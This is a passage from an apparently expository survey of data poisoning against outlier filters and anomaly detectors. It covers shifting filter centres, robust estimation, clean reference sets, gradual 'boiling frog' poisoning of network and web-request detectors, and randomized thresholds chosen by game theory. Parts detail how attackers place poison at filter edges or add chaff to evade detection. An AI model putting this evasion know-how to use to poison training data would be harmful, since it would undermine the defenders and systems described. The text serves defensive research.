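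Sacrificing examples can be a poor choice for an attacker who wants to move the average. If the attacker can add 80 examples, sacrificing 50 lets them place the other 30 at about 2.9, which moves the average by 0.08. Placing all 80 just inside the original threshold moves it by 0.15. Sacrifice makes more sense when the examples the attacker wants to keep cannot avoid a high score, as with a conspicuous backdoor trigger, or when junk examples take almost no effort to submit. A stricter quota also takes fewer junk examples to fill, only about ten for a 1% rule on the same data.

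With many features, a looser percentile may help the attacker very little. In the example with 10,000 features, where nearly all genuine examples lie about 100 from the centre, the same sacrifice would raise a distance threshold only from about 101.2 to 102.

### When the attacker moves the class centres

Steinhardt and colleagues measured how much protection a sphere and slab filter loses when the defender has to estimate the class centres. They replaced the true centres with averages calculated from the poisoned data. At a poison ratio of 30%, their attack then raised the error of a support vector machine from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. With the true centres, the certified limits on the error at that ratio were 7% and 10%.

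Much of this is due to the slab score, which counts only distance along the line joining the two class centres, so anyone who moves a centre also changes the direction in which distance is measured. Suppose the true centres are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the attacker puts poison labelled as the first class at (5, 5). With the true centres, this poison has a slab score of 4 × 5 = 20 and lies 7.1 from its own centre. If poison makes up 40% of the first class, that class's average moves to (2, 2). The line from this new centre to (4, 0) is at right angles to the line from it to the poison, so the slab score is 0. The poison's distance to its centre also falls to 4.2, which a sphere threshold may well allow.

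Poison could realistically make up 40% of one class in this experiment. If an attacker adds poison equal to 30% of the clean data and puts all of it in one of two equal classes, that class becomes 37.5% poison. Steinhardt and colleagues' attack on MNIST-1-7 put almost all of its poison at one point.

Smaller amounts of poison cannot turn the slab nearly as far. With a ratio of 5% aimed at one class, the poison at (5, 5) would still have a slab score of 14 and a distance of 6.4. Consistent with this, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both data sets as resilient at ratios up to 5%. On MNIST-1-7, the training loss stayed at or below 0.12. The certificate is less firm than the one for a fixed filter because the worst attack now depends on how the attacker divides the poison among up to four points. Steinhardt and colleagues searched the possible divisions by random sampling, which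 can miss the worst one.

Koh and colleagues found the same stability when designing attacks. At a poison ratio of 3%, the class centres moved so little that attacks designed against a filter fitted to clean data were effective without updating the filter. Recalculating it as the attack developed made the attacks only slightly better. For distance and slab filters at such low ratios, the danger comes mostly from poison that fits within the existing accepted region, and much less from the attacker's ability to move that region.

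### Why defenders fit thresholds anyway

A fixed threshold goes out of date when the genuine data drift. If their average in the one-feature example moves from 0 to 1, a filter fixed at 3 units from 0 rejects 2.3% of them instead of 0.27%. At an average of 2, it rejects 16%. A filter that recalculates its centre avoids these false positives, but an attacker can imitate drift over repeated rounds.

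Many defenders also have no trustworthy data for setting a fixed threshold. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) observe in *META-SIFT* that it has become common for every source of training data to be untrusted. Their example is CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. A defender in this position can make the fitted statistics harder for poisoned data to shift, or can try to create a small set of clean data.

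### Robust statistics with many features

Good robust replacements for the mean and the spread exist when the data has only a few features. Rousseeuw and Hubert show a plot of body weight against brain weight for 28 animal species, three of them dinosaurs with heavy bodies and small brains. An ellipse fitted with the ordinary mean and covariance stretches towards the dinosaurs, which end up close to its edge. The Minimum Covariance Determinant method instead looks for the most compact subset of a chosen size and fits the ellipse to that, which leaves the dinosaurs well outside. The method works best with at least five times as many examples as features, and Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend other methods for more than about 20 features.

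Taking the median of each feature separately does not solve the problem when there are many features. In the earlier data with 10,000 features, suppose the attacker adds 3 poisoned examples for every 100 genuine ones, each with a value of 1 on every feature. Both that value and the examples' total distance of 100 are typical of genuine data. But the poisoned examples move the median of every feature by about 0.038 in the same direction, which shifts the centre by 0.038 × √10,000, or 3.8. The ordinary mean would have moved by only 2.9.

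Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points, can fail in the same way. The Tukey median, which combines medians taken along every direction, keeps the error independent of the number of features, but nobody knows how to calculate it efficiently in general.

A practical solution is spectral filtering, described earlier, which removes extreme examples along the direction of greatest variance. It works because poison cannot move the mean far without also inflating the variance. If a share ν of the data moves the mean by δ in some direction, the poisoned examples must lie about δ/ν away in that direction on average. They then add at least ν × (δ/ν)², or δ²/ν, to the variance. With 3% poison, a shift of 0.3 adds 3 to a variance that should be 1, which a defender can easily see. A shift of 0.05 adds only 0.08. The filter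 therefore limits the attacker to shifts too small to raise the variance noticeably.

The algorithm in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) still begins with a distance check, discarding examples that lie very far from more than a small fraction of the others. The check compares pairs of examples, so it has no centre for the attacker to move. With high probability it removes no genuine data, but it leaves poison at distances of order √d, where d is the number of features, which the spectral steps then have to handle.

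The spectral filter also calculates its threshold from poisoned data, but an assumption about the genuine data protects it. In the basic version that Diakonikolas and Kane describe, the defender knows how quickly the genuine data should thin out away from their centre. The algorithm looks for a cut-off beyond which there are several times more examples than that rate allows, and removes everything past it. They prove that at least two-thirds of the removed examples are poison, so each pass leaves the data cleaner.

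The guarantee depends on the assumption about the genuine data. If a small genuine group, such as customers in one country, differs from the rest in a consistent way, it can raise the variance just as poison does, and the filter may remove it. The proof for normally distributed data also requires on the order of d/ν² examples, which is about 11 million for 10,000 features and 3% poison, ignoring constant factors.

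### The error that no method can remove

For normal data with known covariance, the spectral filter's error is at most of order ν√log(1/ν). *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) proves the same bound. If the defender knows only that the variance is bounded, the error grows to order √ν. With 1% poison (ν = 0.01), and ignoring constants, the two errors are about 0.02 and 0.1 standard deviations.

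A better algorithm cannot reduce the second figure much. Suppose 99% of the values are 0 and 1% are 10. The true mean is 0.1 if the tens are a rare but genuine part of the data, and 0 if they are poison. Both explanations are consistent with a variance of at most 1, and more data of the same kind will not show which is right. Any estimate will therefore be off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. Under the stronger assumption that the genuine data are normal, the unavoidable error is only of order ν, as shown earlier. With no assumption at all about the genuine data, Diakonikolas and Kane show that the attacker can make the error as large as they like.

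Robust estimation also addresses only the attacker's influence over the filter. If the defender keeps the sphere and slab scores, a robust centre can prevent the jump to 40% error on MNIST-1-7, but even a perfectly estimated centre would leave the IMDB film reviews as easy to poison as they were under the oracle filter.

### What a clean reference set requires

A clean reference set lets the defender fit the threshold to scores that the attacker has not influenced. If the set is small, however, the threshold will still be imprecise. A defender who sets a threshold at the 95th percentile of 100 clean scores aims to reject 5% of genuine data, but because of chance the true rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%. With 1,000 clean scores, it will usually be between about 4% and 6%.

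Published defences need very different numbers of clean examples. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, list several that use 100 or 1,000. Another, De-Pois, uses 20% of the training data by default, which is 10,000 images on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When the share falls towards 0.5%, De-Pois's accuracy drops from about 0.9 to 0.7. Someone has to check each example, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the set.

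A larger set is also more likely to contain poison. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples is entirely clean about 37% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 almost never is. Zeng and colleagues found that people looking for poisoned images were good at spotting wrong labels but close to guessing when the attacker had slightly altered the image and left the label correct. By Han and colleagues' account of that study, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images. At that rate, inspecting the sample of 100 raises the chance that it is clean only from 37% to about 42%.

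Zeng and colleagues then measured how slight contamination affects five defences that rely on clean data. One of them detects poisoned images from their frequency patterns. It caught 99.95% of the poison with 100 clean reference images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned, far worse than the 50% expected from guessing. For another defence, which tries to remove backdoors from a trained model, eight poisoned images among 1,000 raised the attack's success rate from about 13% to 82%.

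A simple percentile threshold is less fragile than these defences, which use the reference set to train a detector or repair a model. Adding one extreme score to 100 clean ones moves a threshold at the 95th percentile by about one place in the ranking, or from about 1.96 to 2.05 for a normally distributed feature. At the 99th percentile the protection is much weaker, because the bad score can take the only place above the threshold. The result also changes if the defender uses the reference set to fit the score itself, as Paudice and colleagues do with their outlier detectors.

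Choosing the least unusual examples as the reference set doesn't solve the problem either. Zeng and colleagues tried picking the images closest to their class average, which amounts to trusting the sphere score. Against a standard backdoor attack, 63% of the chosen images were clean, compared with the 66.7% expected from a random choice. Their own method, Meta-Sift, assumes that poisoned data follow a different pattern from clean data, so it tries to divide the data such that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. It selected entirely clean sets under a wide range of existing attacks. A filter-aware attacker would try to make the two patterns as similar as possible while still doing damage.

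SAGE, a defence by Han and colleagues, uses a reference set that contains both clean and poisoned examples. An expert who examines examples closely enough to certify some as clean will probably also find some that are poisoned, but most defences don't use the poisoned ones. SAGE compares each training image with the verified examples, using a measure of similarity learned from a separate data set, and rejects images that resemble the known poison more than the known clean examples. On CIFAR-10, against three attacks that aim to get one chosen image misclassified, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting. It discarded less than 2% of the training data, and the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. Covering the classes evenly with clean examples mattered more than having many of them. The defender must already have found a few examples of the attack, so SAGE is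 better suited to cleaning up after an attack is discovered than to stopping one that nobody has noticed.

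## Proofs and measurements for repeated retraining

Each time a filter retrains, an attacker can shift it a little. The attacker submits poison that the current filter accepts, retraining moves the filter's centre towards that poison, and the next round's poison can be a little further from the original centre. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) calls this a "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale about boiling a frog by heating the water slowly.

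Later rounds of poisoning may add very little. Suppose a filter starts with a centre at 0 and a radius of 3, and each week the defender recalculates the centre from that week's accepted data alone. If all of that data is poison placed at the filter's edge, the centre moves to 3, then 6, then 9. If only 5% is poison and the genuine values still average 0, the centre moves to 0.15 in the first week. Poison at 3.15 then moves it only to 0.1575, and the third week adds less than 0.0004. The reach of gradual poisoning therefore depends mainly on how much genuine data arrives with the poison.

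Kloft and Laskov worked this out for their detector, which has a constant radius r and a centre that moves as data arrive. The attacker has a target in mind, such as a malicious web request, that currently lies outside the accepted region. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by relative displacement, which is the distance the centre has moved towards the target, divided by the radius:

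D = (c_i − c_0) · a / r.

Here c_0 is the starting centre, c_i is the centre after i new points, and a is a vector of length 1 pointing from the starting centre to the target. If the target lies four radii from the starting centre, the detector accepts it once D reaches 3. As in a single training run, the attacker gains most in each step by placing the poison on the edge of the region. The best point on the edge here is directly between the centre and the target.

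### When every new point is poison

Suppose the detector starts with n genuine points and keeps everything it accepts. The first poisoned point moves the average by r/(n+1), the second by r/(n+2), and so on. After i poisoned points,

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the displacement D. With n = 1,000, a displacement of 3 takes about 19,086 poisoned points, and a displacement of 5 takes about 147,000. Nelson and Joseph published the original version of this result in 2006. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to work on detectors for email viruses and network intrusions.

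These figures assume that the detector updates after every point. The attack needs more points when updates are less frequent, because all the poison in a batch has to pass the same filter. If the defender retrains ten times, the best attack needs about 34,400 points to reach a displacement of 3, and with four rounds it needs 255,000. Three rounds are never enough, because the old data keep the centre from moving a full radius in any one round.

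Keeping all the data also makes the detector slow to follow genuine changes, which is the reason for updating it in the first place. Most such detectors therefore keep a window of n points and discard one whenever they accept another. In the simplest version, which Kloft and Laskov call "average-out", the detector subtracts the current average instead of a particular old point. Each poisoned point then moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it, so

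D = i/n.

With a window of 1,000, a displacement of 3 takes 3,000 points instead of 19,086. The number of points needed grows only in proportion to the window size. Discarding a random point gives the same result on average.

Kloft and Laskov treat discarding the oldest point as essentially equivalent, but a direct calculation gives a faster attack. Each poisoned point moves the average by more than r/n because the point it replaces lies behind the current centre. The discarded points are at first genuine ones near the original centre, and later old poisoned ones that the centre has passed. The centre eventually moves about two radii for every n poisoned points, and the displacement of 3 takes only about 1,670 poisoned points.

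The defender could instead discard the stored point nearest to the new one. This keeps the window varied and forces the attacker to replace points that already lie roughly where the attacker wants them. The rule works reasonably well with few features. Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack on a window of 100 normally distributed points and found that with two features, the centre moved about as slowly as if the detector had kept all its data. With 100 features, the centre moved faster than under the average-out rule.

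They explain the difference with a rough geometric argument. If n equal balls fill the accepted region, each has a radius of about r/n^(1/d), where d is the number of features. For n = 100, the radius is about 0.1r with two features and 0.95r with 100 features. In high dimensions even the nearest stored point is usually far away, so replacing it still moves the centre a long way.

### When genuine data pull the centre back

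An attacker rarely controls everything a detector sees. Kloft and Laskov next assume that each new point is poison with probability ν, that the genuine points average 0, and that the detector accepts all of them. A poisoned point moves the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. A genuine point moves it back by D/n on average, because it lies D radii behind the centre. The expected displacement after the next point is therefore

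E(D_next) = E(D) + [ν − (1−ν)E(D)] / n.

The forward push is always ν, but the backward pull grows with the displacement. They balance when D = ν/(1−ν), and the expected displacement never exceeds this value. At a poison share of 5%, the limit is 0.053 radii. The centre covers about 61% of that distance in the first n points and 99% in the first 5n.

A single training run with a fixed centre lets an attacker who controls a share ν of the data move the average by ν radii. Endless retraining raises this only to ν/(1−ν), which equals the poison ratio ε because ν = ε/(1+ε). At a 5% share, the shift grows from 0.050 to 0.053 radii, and at 50% it grows from 0.5 to 1. An attacker with a small share therefore gains almost nothing from repeated retraining, provided the detector keeps accepting the genuine data.

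The limit applies to the average displacement, but Kloft and Laskov also prove that the variation around this average approaches zero as the window and the number of points grow. In their simulation, which used a 5% poison share, a 100,000-point window and 500,000 new points, the measured displacement closely followed the formula.

The formula also shows that reaching a displacement of D takes a poison share ν of at least D/(1+D), which is 75% for a displacement of 3. However, such a large displacement would leave much of the genuine data outside the accepted region, where it could no longer pull the centre back.

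### How the centre can break away

Once the detector starts rejecting genuine points, those points no longer pull the centre back, while the poison pushes as hard as before. As the centre moves, the detector rejects more genuine points, and eventually losing them weakens the pull more than the growing distance strengthens it. If the poison can push the centre past that stage, the centre keeps moving away from the genuine data.

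The one-feature example shows where this happens. The genuine values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the radius is 3. For a large window, the table compares the simple limit with the point where the centre settles when the detector rejects genuine values outside its radius.

| Poison share | Limit if all genuine values pass (radii) | Where the centre settles (radii) | False positives at that point |
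|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.4% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.51 | 7.1% |
| 33% | 0.49 | no limit | rises towards 100% |

The simple formula is accurate up to a share of about 20%, but the centre escapes at about 33%. A tighter radius would lower the 33% figure, because the detector would start rejecting genuine values sooner.

False positives therefore provide a warning. Kloft and Laskov propose that the defender monitor the false positive rate and, if it exceeds a chosen level α, stop updating and restore an earlier safe version of the detector. While the alarm is silent, the expected displacement is at most

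(ν + α(1−ν)) / ((1−ν)(1−α)).

Rejecting genuine points has two effects, which is why α appears twice. The detector loses up to a share α of the points that pull the centre back, which gives the factor (1−α) in the denominator. It also tends to lose the points furthest from the target, so the average of the remaining points shifts towards the target. No genuine point lies more than one radius from the starting centre, so this shift adds at most α(1−ν) to the push.

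At a poison share of 5%, adding an alarm that triggers when the false-positive rate reaches α = 1% raises the limit from 0.053 to 0.063. The limit rises because the calculation now allows the detector to reject some genuine data, whereas the earlier one assumed it rejected none. In the one-feature example, false positives reach 1% when the centre has moved about 0.22 radii. The alarm stops the attack there even if the poison share is high enough for the centre to break away.

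For the alarm to work, the defender must be able to recognise genuine points that the detector has rejected. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate. But the rejected data may include attacks, so the overall rejection rate is not the false positive rate. Their experiments used 500 held-out requests known to be genuine, and a defender would need a similar clean reference set. With 500 requests, their suggested alarm level of 0.5% corresponds to two or three rejections, which makes the measurement rather coarse.

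The alarm can also stop useful updates. If the genuine data drifts, the old detector will reject more of it, just as it would during an attack. An attacker who cannot reach the target might still push the centre far enough to set off the alarm repeatedly, leaving the defender with an out-of-date detector.

### When the radius also changes

All these bounds depend on the radius staying constant. Kloft and Laskov think this is realistic because operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at false alarms. They warn that updating it automatically would let an attacker poison the radius too.

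Suppose the defender recalculates both the centre and the standard deviation each week, and accepts anything within 3 standard deviations of the centre. The attacker supplies 10% of the data and always places it at the current upper limit. That limit starts at 3, rises to 4.2, 5.2, 6.0 and 6.7 over the next four weeks, and keeps rising. If the attacker supplied 5%, the limit would settle at 4.24, the same value as in the earlier calculation for a single run. With a constant radius, an attacker supplying 10% could raise the limit only to about 3.35.

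The false positive alarm would not detect this attack, because the filter rejects fewer genuine values as the accepted region grows in both directions. A radius based on medians would stop growing early.

The bounds also assume poison arrives at a steady rate. An attacker might send it in a burst when there is little genuine traffic, such as at night. With an average-out window of 1,000, a burst of 180 poisoned points moves the centre by 0.18 radii, even if they make up only 1% of the day's traffic. A steady 1% would move it by at most about 0.01 radii. The defender therefore has to limit the poison share over any period long enough to replace a large part of the window, which is harder than limiting it over a whole day.

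Finally, Kloft and Laskov assume that the detector starts from clean data. Some defenders use earlier models to clean the next model's training data, keeping only examples that several of the earlier models accept. Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker who knows those models can craft examples that they all accept, and so poison the new model in the same gradual way.

### A test on web traffic

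To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute and drew 2,950 of them at random. For targets, they used 69 malicious requests from 20 classes of attack, produced with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer defences. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contains, which gives about 16.8 million possible features. But about 250 directions in that feature space were enough to capture 99% of the variation in the genuine requests.

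The attacker cannot always submit the ideal poisoned point, because it may not correspond to any real request. Finding the valid byte sequence closest to it is computationally intractable in general, so Kloft and Laskov joined pieces of genuine requests in proportions that approximated the ideal point. An attacker can put the result in a part of the request that the web server ignores, but the result may be long enough to look suspicious.

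In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all the new data. The detector had 250 training points and a radius set for a 0.1% false positive rate, and it used the rule that discards the nearest stored point. The attack succeeded for all 20 classes after overwriting between 2% and 35% of the training points, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. An earlier version of Kloft and Laskov's paper gives the range as 0% to 35%. The centre moved about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts, and Kloft and Laskov attribute this to the approximations needed to build real requests.

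The attacks needed so little poison because the targets were already close to the accepted region. In a separate measurement with 1,000 training points, they lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside its boundary. At such short distances, keeping all the data hardly helps the defender, since reaching the furthest target would take about 196 poisoned points with unlimited memory and 179 with an average-out window of 1,000. Nelson and Joseph proved that with unlimited memory the number of poisoned points needed grows exponentially with distance, but this growth matters only for targets much further away.

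Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic helps more. Kloft and Laskov used the formula ν ≥ D/(1+D) to calculate the share an attacker would need for each class. The lowest was 5.5%, for an attack on the WebAdmin server software, and the highest was 15.2%, for one on Microsoft's web server. The share was below 10% for five of the 20 classes and 13% to 15% for the rest. They note that supplying that much traffic could be very expensive on a busy website. On a quiet one, it might take only a few hundred requests a day.

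They then simulated the easiest and hardest cases against an average-out detector. The formula predicted that the WebAdmin attack would need a poison share of 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. For the attack on Microsoft's server, the formula predicted 15.2%, and the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. This is good evidence that the formula works for web requests like these, even though their distribution may not meet all the proof's assumptions. The evidence is weaker for other traffic, since the requests came from one institute and the simulations covered only two targets.

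A false positive alarm is also less useful when the targets are this close. In the one-feature example, the centre could move 0.22 radii before a 1% alarm sounded, and all 20 targets were closer than that. If false positives rose equally slowly on real traffic, the detector would accept the malicious request before the alarm alerted the defender.

### Weekly retraining on a backbone network

Rubinstein and colleagues studied a detector whose reference is a set of directions instead of a centre. It monitors the links of a large network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which traffic varies most, and scores each new measurement by the part those directions don't explain, much like the subspace score. Each week, it recalculates the directions and the threshold from the previous week's traffic,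 after removing anything it flagged as anomalous.

To send a flood along a particular route without setting off the detector, the attacker spends the days or weeks beforehand adding extra traffic, which Rubinstein and colleagues call chaff, to that route. The chaff makes traffic on the route vary more. PCA's main directions are those in which traffic varies most, so one of them shifts towards that route, and the later flood looks like normal variation.

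They compared three kinds of attacker:

- An uninformed attacker adds a constant amount of chaff at random times.
- A locally informed attacker can see the traffic on one incoming link, and adds chaff only when it is above average, with more chaff at higher peaks.
- A globally informed attacker can see every link, knows the future traffic and can add chaff anywhere. Nobody could do this in practice, but it gives an idea of the worst case.

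The second strategy increases the variance more per unit of chaff than the first, because it raises existing peaks instead of adding traffic at random.

The experiments used traffic from Abilene, a research network with 12 main nodes across the United States. In the group's first results, from 2008, the detector missed 4% of the simulated floods after training on clean data. A locally informed attacker who increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled this rate, and an average increase of 10% raised it to 24%. These attacks took place within a single training week.

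In the boiling frog version, the attacker starts with a small amount of chaff and increases it every week. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes tests with weekly growth of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The amount of chaff doubles in about five weeks at 15% and about 70 weeks at 1%. The two faster schedules made the detector miss significantly more floods within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to reach the same level but were harder to notice. According to Nelson, gradual poisoning could eventually raise the miss rate as high as the one-week attacks did, with almost unnoticeable weekly increases in total traffic.

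Kloft and Laskov's finding that a small attacker gains very little from patience does not apply to the network detector, which recalculates both its directions and its threshold every week. Their detector has a constant radius and a centre that genuine data hold in place. The network detector's attacker also supplies more chaff each week, whereas theirs has a constant share of the data.

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, also called ANTIDOTE, changes both the directions and the threshold. It replaces PCA with PCA-Grid, which searches for directions with a large median absolute deviation instead of a large variance.

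The original threshold also had to change, because its formula assumes that the unexplained part of the traffic follows a normal distribution. With PCA-Grid, large values are more common than a normal distribution predicts, and Nelson found that the old formula would flag too much benign traffic. ANTIDOTE instead uses a Laplace distribution, which treats large values as more likely. With ordinary PCA, the two formulas give nearly the same threshold, so the problem appeared only after the researchers had made the directions more robust.

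ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original detector on clean data and much better on poisoned data. With a moderate amount of chaff, the original detector did little better than random guessing, while 10% chaff only slightly reduced ANTIDOTE's ability to separate attacks from normal traffic. The improvement covered nearly all of the network's 144 routes. Ordinary PCA was weak on some routes, such as those between Chicago and Los Angeles, where it already explained so much of the variation that a flood was hard to detect. PCA-Grid largely removed these weaknesses, although one route at the Washington node remained moderately vulnerable.

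These results come from one network and simulated floods. The main tests involve an attacker who poisons a single route and cannot delay or delete existing traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues expect an attacker who can add chaff in many places to be more powerful.

Gradual poisoning has worked against other kinds of system too. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012) used it to show the limits of anomaly detection in network coordinate systems, which estimate how long messages will take to travel between computers. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) attacked detectors for industrial control systems that used autoencoders, neural networks trained to reproduce normal data. The poisoning succeeded, but they found these detectors more robust than those in other fields.

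## Game models of choosing and changing the threshold

A defender who always uses the same threshold gives the attacker a fixed target. The proofs so far assume that the defender's rule is fixed and determine how much harm the attacker's best response can do. In game models, the defender chooses the rule, expecting that response.

Suppose an operator can use a strict filter or a loose one. The strict filter discards some genuine data, which adds 1 unit to the operator's loss. Poison near the centre passes either filter and does 1 unit of harm. Distant poison does 3 units, but only the loose filter lets it through. The table gives the operator's total loss.

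| | Poison near the centre | Distant poison |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 2 | 1 |
| Loose filter | 1 | 3 |

An operator who is always strict risks a loss of 2, and one who is always loose risks 3. Neither choice is stable. Against the strict filter, the attacker puts the poison near the centre, so the filter discards genuine data without stopping any poison. The operator then does better by loosening the filter, and the attacker responds by moving the poison outwards. The operator tightens the filter again, and the cycle repeats.

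A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. This game has no equilibrium if each player must settle on one option, but it has one in mixed strategies, where the players choose at random with set probabilities. If the operator is strict with probability p, poison near the centre does 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p damage on average, and distant poison does p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. The two are equal at p = 2/3, where the average damage is 5/3 whatever the attacker does. Any other value of p gives the attacker an option that does more damage.

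Randomizing still helps if the attacker knows the probabilities, but not if the attacker sees the result of the draw before choosing the poison. Such an attacker sends near poison to the strict filter and distant poison to the loose one, so the average loss becomes (2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 3) = 7/3, which is worse than always being strict. The operator should therefore draw the threshold after the data have arrived and keep the result private.

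The 5/3 is also an average, and the loss in a single round can still be 3. This matters if the attacker needs to succeed only once, as with some backdoors. If the operator draws a new threshold each week and keeps whatever passes, distant poison submitted for five weeks has an 87% chance of passing the filter at least once.

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it before choosing a response. If the leader's strategy is mixed, the follower sees the probabilities but not which option is drawn. The example is a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain, so an operator who publishes the probabilities still loses only 5/3. An operator who has to commit to a single filter does best with the strict one, which loses 2.

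### Choosing a filter radius at random

Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, apply this reasoning to a filter that rejects everything more than a distance θ from the centre. The attacker divides the poison into groups and places n_i examples at distance r_i. The defender chooses θ at the same time. The defender's loss is

the sum of E(r_i, n_i) over every group with r_i ≤ θ, plus Γ(θ),

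where E is the harm done by poison that gets through and Γ is the cost of rejecting genuine data. E grows with distance from the centre, and Γ grows as the radius shrinks. The attacker's payoff equals the defender's whole loss, so the attacker benefits from rejected genuine data as well as from accepted poison.

A fixed radius is almost never an equilibrium here, for the same reason as in the example. The exception is when the distance within which poison no longer benefits the attacker equals the distance below which tightening the filter hurts the defender more than it helps. A fixed radius is then optimal because it removes the attacker's incentive to poison, and the defender can accept the loss it causes.

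Otherwise the equilibrium is mixed, and the harm done by poison at a given radius, multiplied by the chance that the filter accepts it, must be the same for every radius the defender sometimes uses. If poison at one radius had a lower expected payoff, the attacker would ignore it, and the defender could loosen that setting slightly and keep more genuine data at no extra risk. In the two-filter example, near poison does harm 1 and always passes, while distant poison does harm 3 and passes a third of the time, so both have an expected harm of 1.

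Ou and Samavi use this property to calculate a strategy:

1. Measure the harm from poison and the cost of filtering at several fixed thresholds, and fit curves for E and Γ.
2. Choose how many radii to mix, and pick starting values for them.
3. Calculate the probabilities that make the attacker indifferent between those radii.
4. Add the harm from putting all the poison at the smallest radius, where it always passes, to the average cost of filtering.
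5. Adjust the radii to reduce this total, and repeat from step 3 until it stops improving.

They tested the method with a support vector machine on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, and let the attacker control 20% of the training data. Choosing at random between two filters, one removing 5.8% of the data and the other 15.7%, with nearly equal probability gave an accuracy of 85.6%. Using three filters, at 5.8%, 9.4% and 16.3% with probabilities of about a third each, gave 86.1%, and more filters improved accuracy only slightly. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, Ou (2020) reports an accuracy of 84.8% for the best fixed filter.

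The gain of 1.3 percentage points is about 18 of the 1,381 test emails, so chance could account for some of it. The best fixed filters that Ou lists are all at multiples of 10%, while the mixed strategies use values in between, so a finer search for a fixed filter might also narrow the gap. The published probabilities are also hard to reconcile. Under the equal-payoff condition, the two-filter strategy implies that poison at the 5.8% setting does about twice the harm of poison at 15.7%, while the three-filter strategy implies that it does three times the harm of poison at 16.3%. For both to hold, the harm would have to fall by a third between 15.7% and 16.3%, which suggests that at least one of the strategies only roughly approximates the equilibrium.

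In Ou's other comparisons, the mixed strategy beat the fixed filter by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Four of them used a clean starting set and a combined score, which is accuracy minus 0.2 points for every 1% of genuine data removed. In one, the mixed strategy was less accurate than the fixed filter (82.7% against 83.5%) but had a higher combined score because it removed 0.9% of the genuine data instead of 8.7%. In two of the four, the printed combined scores don't match the printed accuracy and removal figures. Recalculating the scores puts the fixed filter ahead, by 91.5 to 90.7 in one case and 87.1 to 86.3 in the other. These may be misprints, but the advantages Ou reports in those two cases are only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

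Using a better score helped more than randomising the threshold. On Spambase, replacing distance from the centre with a score that allows for the shape of the data raised the best fixed filter's combined result from 81.8% to 86.2%. Randomising the threshold did not help a loss filter trained on clean data. With the threshold at a loss of 1, poison did very little harm, and the filter removed 9% of the genuine emails on Spambase and 0.6% of the genuine images on MNIST-1-7. Ou's method therefore chose that threshold every time.

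The model also assumes that the filter's strictness doesn't affect how much harm the accepted poison does. In practice, a strict filter leaves fewer genuine examples to outweigh the poison, as in the earlier calculation with 10,000 features, and Ou saw the same effect on Spambase. The model further assumes that both players know E and Γ, although the defender keeps the draw secret. A defender can estimate those curves by attacking their own model, but the estimates will mislead if the real attacker has a different goal from the simulated one, such as planting a backdoor.

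### Attackers who lose something when the filter catches them

In a zero-sum game the defender gains nothing from announcing the probabilities, but they can gain if the attacker also has costs of their own. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) studies intrusion detection, where an attacker guessing passwords can make more attempts per second at a higher risk that the defender blocks their address. The paper calculates equilibria from the measured error rates of a real detector. Across 34 of the detector's error curves, randomising cut the defender's expected cost by an average of 9% in the Nash equilibrium and 15% in the Stackelberg equilibrium, compared with the best fixed threshold. The reduction is larger in the Stackelberg equilibrium, where the defender commits to announced probabilities, because an attacker who sees the risk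 of a strict threshold chooses a weaker attack.

In the two detailed examples from Lisý and colleagues, the attacker used less than half the intensity that a fixed threshold would have allowed. The deterrent can cause many false alarms when it applies, since 13.5% of the time the defender used a threshold that flagged almost 80% of harmless events. Lisý and colleagues also prove that the exact optimum sometimes requires infinitely many thresholds, though a modest number comes close, and even two can substantially reduce the defender's losses. The results apply to poisoning only if rejection hurts the attacker, and it does little harm to someone who can open a new account for free.

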